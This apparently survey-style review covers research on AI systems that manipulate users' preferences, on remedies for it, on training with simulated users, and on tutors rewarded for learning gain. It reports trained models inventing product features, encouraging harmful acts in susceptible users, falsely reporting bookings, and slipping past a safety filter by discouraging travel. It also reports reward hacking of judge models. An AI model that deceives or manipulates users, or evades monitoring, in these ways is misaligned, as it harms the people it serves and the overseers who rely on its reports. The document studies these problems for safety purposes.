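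If a program checks whether the assistant's answer to a homework problem is 75, the causal path runs directly from the reply to the reward, so changing the student doesn't raise the reward. If the student clicks thumbs-up after reading, the path runs through the student's state, so flattery can raise the reward. If the reward comes from a test a week later, the path also runs through the student's state, so the causal diagram has the same shape for a good tutor as for a flatterer, although in the tutor's case the company wants the reward to depend on how the student changes.

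Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with inaction. This definition includes accidental influence. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random might unsettle people, and this would count as an incentive even though changes in the people don't affect the system's reward.

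A system can also raise its score by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Similarly, an AI tutor scored on the average result of next week's test can raise that average by driving away weak students, if they can drop out before taking it.

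Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive can therefore stay hidden until a developer changes the training method. To show this, they built a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point in the current round and adds one point in the next. They set the agent's objective to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. When they added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many agents cooperated even though the reward was the same. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher in later rounds,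 so the training method kept them.

In a simulated news service, the same addition made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. This shows that the way a developer selects models can matter as much as the reward, though the simulation can't establish how strong the effect is in real life because it assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see. For example, a company might train an assistant only on single replies and then keep whichever version brings the most users back the next month. That selection would favour lasting effects on users that the training reward never measured.

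Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the small games but failed in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues later found that rotation slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in readers' interests, but eventually produced a more accurate recommender and more drift.

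### Penalising shifts in preferences

One remedy is to keep rewarding the system for satisfying people but penalize it for changing them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. The researchers also choose some "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change at all, and another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural. The new recommender's reward is the sum of three scores, which measure how well the items people choose fit their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

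They tested this on simulated users in a setting they designed to reward manipulation. The scores below are totals per user over a run.

| Score for the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender satisfied the preferences it had instilled in users but would have been nearly worthless by their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, which a company would notice. The penalty still helped when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users themselves. However, the unpenalised recommender's three scores totalled 7.17 under the learned model, when the true total was 3.36. The penalised recommender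 still scored higher under that model, but a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the harm.

For the singer, both safe shifts amount to staying in state A. With equal weights, leaving the singer alone scores 60 + 60 + 60 = 180, and talking the singer round scores 90 − 45 − 45 = 0. The penalty prevents influence here, but it only lowers the score for influence and doesn't rule it out. If the singer in state B rated each week above 30 instead of at 10, the system would talk the singer round despite the penalty. This kind of penalty is therefore least likely to prevent influence where influence produces the most enthusiastic users.

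### Rewarding only some causal paths

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive instead of pricing it. They call part of the world delicate if people find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are an example. Their path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action:

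score of action a = total reward when the system does a, with the delicate state set to what it would have been under the default

The system then gets no reward for effects that pass through the delicate state. In their example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns a reward of 10 but is blocked by a person, and the long path earns 1. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

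In the singer example, the objective holds the singer's outlook at A, so moving scores −45 and the bot leaves the singer alone. Enthusiasm in state B, however strong, can't change this, which is an advantage over the penalty. But the 2024 comparison by Carroll and colleagues groups both remedies with natural shifts reward, so both would still push Derek into poetry.

A more practical weakness is that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with readers' interests as the delicate state. It slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Likewise, removing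 a reward for flattery leaves whatever flattery the model learned before preference training.

The score is also hard to compute. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions, because it combines the world after one action with a person shaped by a different action. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate it because they wrote the simulation. For real people, a developer needs a model of how they change, and any errors in that model can make the score wrong.

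### Limits on total influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two at step t is the gap, and a system is acceptable only if

sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B, and gap at every step ≤ δ

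B is a budget for total influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. They do not specify values for B and δ or a measure of distance, and they report no experiments.

Put state A at 0 and state B at 1. Talking the singer round produces a gap of 1 in nine of the ten weeks, or 9 in total, so a budget of 2 or a δ of 0.3 would forbid it. Unlike the penalty, these limits hold however happy the singer becomes. But the formulas have some odd consequences:

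- The second limit restricts how far a person is from the baseline, and doesn't restrict speed. A jump of 0.3 in one day passes, while a gradual change that reaches 0.4 after five years fails. A true speed limit would compare each gap with the one before.
- The gap compares averages. If a system is equally likely to push a person by 0.5 in either direction, the average stays put and the measured influence is zero.
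- The budget charges for a change at every step that it lasts. Applied to a skill, an improvement of 0.2 that a student forgets after a week costs 0.2, and one that lasts a hundred weeks costs 20. A tutor under this budget would do best to teach things that students soon forget.

Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs separately. Where beliefs shape preferences, the system must not increase the expected factual error in those beliefs. This rule limits the direction of a change but not its size, which suits a system meant to correct misconceptions. The rule works only where reliable evidence shows which beliefs are wrong.

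### The baseline, and systems meant to change people

All three remedies need an account of how the person would have changed anyway. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as this baseline. In their simulation, the resulting "natural" preferences also moved, away from the region into which the trained recommenders were driving people. The right baseline for a chat assistant is even less clear. Random text wouldn't show what would happen without the assistant, when the singer might ring a friend, search the web or open a competitor's app. A company could estimate an average baseline by withholding the assistant from a randomly chosen group, but that wouldn't show how any one singer would have changed.

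Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A system that keeps them close to that course passes the test without helping them.

A baseline of no influence does not make sense for a tutor, because a student who is the same after the lesson has learned nothing. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. This allows ordinary teaching, but it also counts against a system that teaches much better than people do, unless the comparison is used to limit only changes other than learning.

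With path-specific objectives, a developer could reward a student's gain in skill and treat the rest of the student's mind, including political views and attachment to the assistant, as "delicate", meaning that the system has no incentive to change it. In their news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues similarly left the recommender free to earn readers' loyalty but removed its incentive to change readers' interests.

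The difficulty is that some of the delicate parts help to produce the skill. Suppose a tutor's explanations add 10 points to a test score, and its encouragement adds another 15 because the student practises more. If the developer treats motivation as delicate, the reward counts only the 10 points and gives the tutor no incentive to encourage the student. If the developer leaves motivation out of the delicate state, the reward also counts the 15 points, however the tutor obtained them. Making the student feel guilty might then be rewarded just as much as encouragement, because both would raise the score through the same causal path, by motivating the student to practise more.

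## Training on simulated users: immediate approval against later outcomes

Theory can show that an objective rewards misleading people, but not whether a language model would learn to mislead them. Testing this on real users could harm them, and researchers would need new users after every round of training. Several groups have therefore used simulated users. One experiment compares rewarding an AI shop assistant for customers' satisfaction at the end of the chat with rewarding it for their satisfaction after they learn what they bought. Another rewards an assistant for thumbs-up clicks from users, some of whom are easy to win over with bad advice.

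### Value before and after the purchase

Suppose a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The shop has three televisions:

- A costs 1,860 dollars and has 8K;
- B costs 1,010 dollars, and its listing doesn't give the resolution;
- C costs 1,438 dollars and has 8K.

Only the assistant can read the listings. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), uses cases like this one. It defines the customer's utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If B doesn't have 8K, buying C has a utility of 1 and buying A has a utility of 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

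Foresight value is the average utility the customer expects after the conversation, based on their beliefs at that point. Hindsight value is the average utility according to a world model, a program that predicts how the purchase will turn out. In both cases the customer's beliefs determine what they buy, but only foresight value also uses those beliefs to judge the result.

Suppose the assistant claims that B has 8K, and the customer becomes 95 percent sure of it. The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest "the listing doesn't say" might have left the customer 50 percent sure, for a foresight value of 0, so the false claim earns a higher foresight reward. If the world model puts the chance that B has 8K at 30 percent, the hindsight value of buying B is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, whatever the assistant claimed. The hindsight value of buying C is 0.3 × (1,010/1,438)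 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. The false claim can still persuade the customer to buy B, but under hindsight that purchase lowers the assistant's reward.

The argument holds only if the world model's prompt excludes the assistant's answer. If the prompt included the claim that B has 8K, the model might treat it as true and predict a happy customer. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. They argue that the world model doesn't even have to be accurate, because the assistant's answers can't influence its errors.

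That removes the incentive to mislead, but training can still reward bad advice if the world model's prediction is wrong. If the model predicted a 90 percent chance that B had 8K, buying B would have a hindsight value of 0.80 and buying C only 0.73. Training would then favour steering customers to B, even if few such televisions had 8K.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from looking only N steps ahead. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards vary within a range R, the estimated difference between two assistants is off by at most

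γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, the limit is 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. The limit covers consequences after the cut-off, but not errors in the simulated consequences.

### Shops, restaurants and courses

The assistants in these experiments advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. A scenario offered three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. Excluding price, an option in each category could be described in 3^8 = 6,561 ways. The customer needed one specific feature and had to ask the assistant about it.

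Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer and served as the world model. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop gave better service. Under immediate feedback, it made this judgment as soon as the conversations ended. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. Under oracle hindsight, it first learned everything about the options. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons per task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the results on 1,200 other scenarios.

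The experiments used two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and two training algorithms. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the assistant writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

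| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the assistant in the top row were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of the conversations must have ended in an unsuitable purchase. With hindsight feedback, utility rose above zero but stayed far below 1. When the 7-billion-weight assistant's own model replaced the larger world model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough world model can be enough. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback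 raised utility.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback told customers. They took the cheapest item in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unknown.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
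|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the assistant had grounds for 73 percent of its positive claims before training and 39 percent afterwards. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probabilities of its answers as a measure of its beliefs. These probabilities changed much less than the claims did, so the researchers concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers.

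The training also had modest effects on unrelated tasks. On the hallucination questions of TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. On a measure of sycophancy, how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, where lower is better. Testing the shop assistant only for sycophancy would barely have revealed that it had begun to invent product features.

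### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Ten people used each version in each of ten scenarios. Participants received a requirement for an item, asked about features or prices, read answers that the assistant had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

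| Training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Buyers who returned the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared these assistants by their first ratings would have found them about equally good. This is the study's most useful result, because it comes from people and doesn't depend on how well a language model simulates a customer. But the participants were shopping to meet a requirement they had been given, with none of their own money at stake. The exercise took about five minutes, and the "later" outcome was a message on the next screen.

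In another check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated customer's purchase decisions matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the majority preference doesn't show how many people disagreed.

### Thumbs-up from users who are easy to win over

Users who ask for personal advice differ much more in what they reward than shoppers who want 8K, who all have the same reason to dislike a false answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need two answers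 to the same question. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the best and worst feedback.

They chose four settings in which they expected trouble and generated about 128,000 opening situations. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as misusing drugs | To encourage it |
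| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To report success, ignore the failure, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and make it sound appealing |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Apart from some of the advice cases, the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

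In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who didn't. Background notes contained hints that the susceptible users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the notes differed in other ways and didn't describe anyone as gullible.

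Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose sound advice earns an average reward of 0.9 from most users and 0.3 from susceptible ones, and harmful encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9. With 2 percent of users susceptible, giving everyone sound advice earns

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888

Encouraging only the susceptible users earns

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900

The gain is small, but there is no loss with the other 98 percent, so targeting produces a net gain at any share above zero. This assumes that something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. With paid raters, the model usually can't make this distinction, because it has no information about who will rate its answer.

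### Tests and safeguards that missed it

Williams and colleagues ran published tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained only with susceptible users. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original model. The test questions lacked the cues that brought out the harmful replies. Reading a sample of real conversations would help more, but if 2 percent of users were susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would still have a 13 percent chance of including none of them.

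They then tried two safeguards. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harm only slightly, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard worked.

The other safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used those conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter was good at detecting harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped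 the assistant from reporting bookings it hadn't made, but it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, and the filter often missed this.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers point out that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that reading the reasoning wouldn't reliably expose the problem.

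The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of people, since 2 percent was enough. That is a fair answer for therapy, the only one of the four settings where they tested it. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore doesn't test the prediction that longer horizons encourage more influence.

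No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies a related risk, in which users deliberately give misleading feedback. A small amount of this feedback was enough to make a model repeat false information to other users. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded harmful answers because they liked them, not to mislead the model.

### From reaction to consequence

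Hindsight ratings would probably have prevented the false booking reports, because training does not reward a false statement if the user discovers it before giving a rating. A simulated traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket gives a bad rating, just as a simulated customer does after buying the wrong television.

But a traveller whom the assistant talks out of a good trip may never find out what they missed. In Liang and colleagues' study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so an assistant could have kept its hindsight ratings from falling by discouraging purchases. Their utility scale also doesn't count missed good purchases, since it gives 0 to any customer who leaves without buying, even if the shop had a suitable product.

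Partial hindsight also gives no information about the options a buyer rejected. In one test case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost 950 dollars and B cost 770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight named A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and later information would confirm that it had adjustable racks. The purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 on the utility scale, but the feedback would not reveal the 0.19 lost by not choosing B. Oracle hindsight would reveal it, but real buyers seldom learn that much about products they didn't buy.

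Rewarding a model based on consequences can also teach it to give harmful advice if the simulation stops before the harm occurs. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the simulated user could act on the advice before giving feedback. Users who took the harmful action had a good experience in the simulation, so the model learned to push them towards it. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

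The experiments also differ in that Liang and colleagues fixed what the customer wanted. The customer needed 8K both before and after the conversation, so the assistant could gain nothing by changing the customer's tastes. If an assistant could persuade people that they never needed 8K, they might give it an excellent rating even after seeing exactly what they had bought. Hindsight corrects mistaken predictions about the world, but like the final reward described by Carroll and colleagues, it relies on the judgement of the person the assistant has changed.

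### How closely simulated users resemble people

In both experiments, researchers told general-purpose language models to act as users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same assistant completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, most of which made its work easier. For example, 49 percent of GPT-4o's messages were polite and only 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once and seldom complained about mistakes.

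The simulators also rated the service inaccurately. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people rated, its overall score was higher than theirs by 18 percent of the rating scale. The gap was especially large for how human the assistant seemed and whether a customer would want to use it again. Inflated ratings matter less for Liang and colleagues' training data, in which the simulated customer chose between two shops, because overrating both shops equally would not change the choice. Trusting the assistant too readily would still bias the data, because it affects what the customer buys.

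Errors can also depend on who the real users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks ranged evenly from those the assistant never completed with a simulated user to those it always completed, so its average with simulated users was 50 percent. Its average with American participants was close to that, at 45.2 percent, but the gaps were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks it had completed in 60 percent of simulated runs, the assistant succeeded with 39 percent of people, and on tasks it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 31 percent. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each.

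The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who trained an assistant only on such simulated users could therefore serve some groups worse than others without noticing the difference in the simulated results.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such differences matter for training. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, using the same algorithm and judges for each copy. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

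The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in simulation, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58 percent of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, using a larger simulator improved results when the simulator was trained on human messages, but brought no clear improvement when it was a role-playing model. These comparisons measure what people prefer in the moment, so they don't show whether a realistic simulator would produce assistants that help people later.

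Which simulator is more realistic also depends on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, simulators trained to imitate users resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. The trained simulators may write like people, but they often failed to follow the detailed instructions about what the customer wanted.

### When the simulator's own reward is gamed

An obvious remedy is to train a simulator to behave more like a person, with another language model as the judge, but this can make the simulator less realistic. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested the method on everyday conversations. The judge scored whether each generated reply had the same meaning and included the same information as the person's real reply. The scores rose throughout training, but the model became worse at predicting people's real replies. It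 had learned to write long, overly accommodating messages that the judge scored highly. In 100 blind comparisons with the real reply, human raters never preferred the output of the judge-trained models. They preferred the original model's reply 36.5 percent of the time.

Training the model directly to give real replies a higher probability raised that figure to 47 percent. When the model also learned to reason in ways that made the real reply more probable, the figure was almost 50 percent, the level at which raters have no preference. Reasoning had made the gaming worse when the model was trained on the judge's reward.

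Gul, Laban and colleagues (*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, 2026) ran into the same problem. They rewarded a simulator for conveying everything the user wanted and for sounding natural. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detection programs classified the simulated user as real.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed as natural |
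|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| A language-model judge's score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| A language-model judge's choice between real and simulated | 24.5% |
| A detector trained once | 11.3% |
| A detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Training with either kind of judge gave worse results than training with no reward for naturalness. The fixed detector gave the worst results, because the simulator soon converged on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the detector failed to catch. Retraining the detector on the simulator's latest output removed that advantage. Even so, only 46.2 percent of the best simulator's conversations were both natural and faithful to the task, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator and 80.2 percent for real conversations.

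*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model as a judge to train a user simulator. The judge was given a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and asked which the person had written. In early runs, the judge rated the generated replies as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward at 5 on the judge's 7-point scale. When people later took the same test on chatbot conversations, they mistook the simulator's reply for the real one 57 percent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, so the simulator may still have been exaggerating features that readers associate with human writing.

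The same difficulty arises when a simulator rewards an assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants rewarded by the simulated user met more of the requirements on a set of real tasks than assistants rewarded by an outside judge, and training needed less computing power. The requirements covered the quality of the answers, not their later effects. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) simulates how users respond to ten recommendations in a row. The trained system earned the highest total reward, but that reward came from the same simulator used to train it, so the paper treats the simulator as a useful but imperfect proxy.

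Most of this work tests whether a simulated user writes the next message as a person would. Training on effects also requires predicting what the person does after the chat, which chat logs usually don't record. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem because the product listing already contained the outcome of a purchase. There is no comparable record of whether someone will regret a decision or, in the case of simulated students used to train tutors, remember a lesson.

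## Training tutors and assistants to increase what users can do

Simulated students can take a test that a program marks, whereas the simulated shoppers had to report their own satisfaction. Several groups have therefore trained AI tutors with a reward based on learning gain. A reward for correct answers could miss poor teaching, since *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring, notes that tutors tuned to answer directly can score high on task success and low on teaching quality. How much a learning-gain reward improves on this depends on which problem the test uses and what the student can see while solving it.

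### Rewarding the tutor when the student solves the problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights to tutor another model, Llama-3.1-8B, in mathematics. They chose problems that the student model solved between 1 and 60 percent of the time on its own. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student attempts the same problem several times with the whole conversation in view, and the solve rate is the share of attempts that are correct. A third model judges the dialogue twice for whether the tutor leaked the answer and twice for whether it was helpful. The pedagogy score is 1 if all four judgements are favourable and 0 otherwise.

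reward = solve rate after the dialogue + (pedagogy − 1) × λ

A dialogue that passes gets a reward equal to the student's solve rate, and one that fails gets the solve rate minus λ. In the jacket problem, suppose the student answers correctly 95 percent of the time after the tutor says "75", but only 60 percent of the time after a hint. With λ = 0, the reward is 0.95 for telling the answer and 0.60 for the hint. With λ = 0.5, the reward for telling drops to 0.45 because it fails, while the hint passes and its reward stays at 0.60.

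| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for doing so, the tutor gave away the answer in nine out of ten dialogues, sometimes by breaking the solution into questions as trivial as "2+3=?". The largest penalty nearly stopped this but lowered the solve rate by 15 points. We can't tell how much of that drop was lost learning, because a student who copies an answer from the conversation also counts as having solved the problem.

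Solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so with any λ above 1, every dialogue that passes gets a higher reward than every dialogue that fails. The tutor with λ = 1.25 still leaked in 15.1 percent of dialogues. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues counted leaks with a different judge model from the one they used in training, so the training judge may have missed some of these leaks. The figures also don't change smoothly with λ. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better than the one with λ = 1 on both measures, so differences of a few points between rows probably mean little.

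In another variant, the researchers dropped the solve rate from the reward and trained the tutor only to satisfy the judges. It leaked answers in 3.4 percent of dialogues, and a separate model that scores teaching quality rated it far above the untrained tutor. But its students improved by only 7.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the untrained tutor, though leaked answers account for some of the latter gain. Google's LearnLM 2.0, a model built for education, had the highest teaching score of the models compared and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. A tutor can therefore get a high teaching score from a model that reads the transcript while helping students little.

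Each dialogue also gets only one reward. Training compares eight dialogues about the same problem and applies each dialogue's score to everything the tutor wrote in it, so a useful hint gets the same credit as a pointless remark two turns later. The 2026 survey describes assigning credit across many turns as a problem for the field.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can apply the method to new problems, and that they hadn't validated the tutor with real students.

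### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test so that tutors should no longer gain by telling the student the answer. They trained four tutors, with 4 to 27 billion weights, again using Llama-3.1-8B as the student. The student's weights never change, so it carries nothing over from one dialogue to the next. A lesson can help it only by providing useful text to reread, so it matters which text the student has during the test.

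The researchers had a language model write a variant of each problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same method. One original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. They kept 8,671 such pairs. Training on one pair works like this:

1. Before any tutoring, the student tries the variant 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the score before.
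2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem in up to 21 messages.
3. A program replaces every message from the tutor with the word "(hidden)".
4. The student tries the variant 16 times with only its own messages in view. The share of correct attempts is the score after.

In the homework case, the student is taught with the jacket problem and tested on the phone problem. If the tutor says "divide 60 by 0.8", those words are no longer available during the test, but if the student writes "60 is 80 percent of the old price, so I divide by 0.8", that sentence is still there and can help with the phone problem.

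The reward starts from the normalised learning gain, a measure that physics teachers have used since the 1990s:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a student's score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, because the lesson closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 also closes a quarter of the gap, so the gain is again 0.25. If the score falls, the gain is the difference, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.30 is a gain of −0.10. The researchers also scale down positive gains when the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are long.

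A judge model then applies two pass-or-fail checks. The first is that everything the tutor said was correct and that it left no student mistake uncorrected. The second is that the tutor didn't hand over the solution. A tutor fails the second check by naming the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" A dialogue that fails either check scores −0.2, whatever the student's gain.

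λ in the earlier study had to offset the reward for telling. Here telling should earn nothing extra, so the gates have little to offset, and Macina and colleagues could use the same settings for all four tutors. A typical training run took 10 to 12 hours and covered 25,600 dialogues, after which the student made about 410,000 attempts at test problems. No school could supply that many tests overnight.

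### What each part of the test contributes

Macina and colleagues then retrained the smallest tutor, leaving out one part of the method each time. The last column shows how a separate model compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a lesson.

| Version of the 4-billion-weight tutor | Simulated gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
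|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

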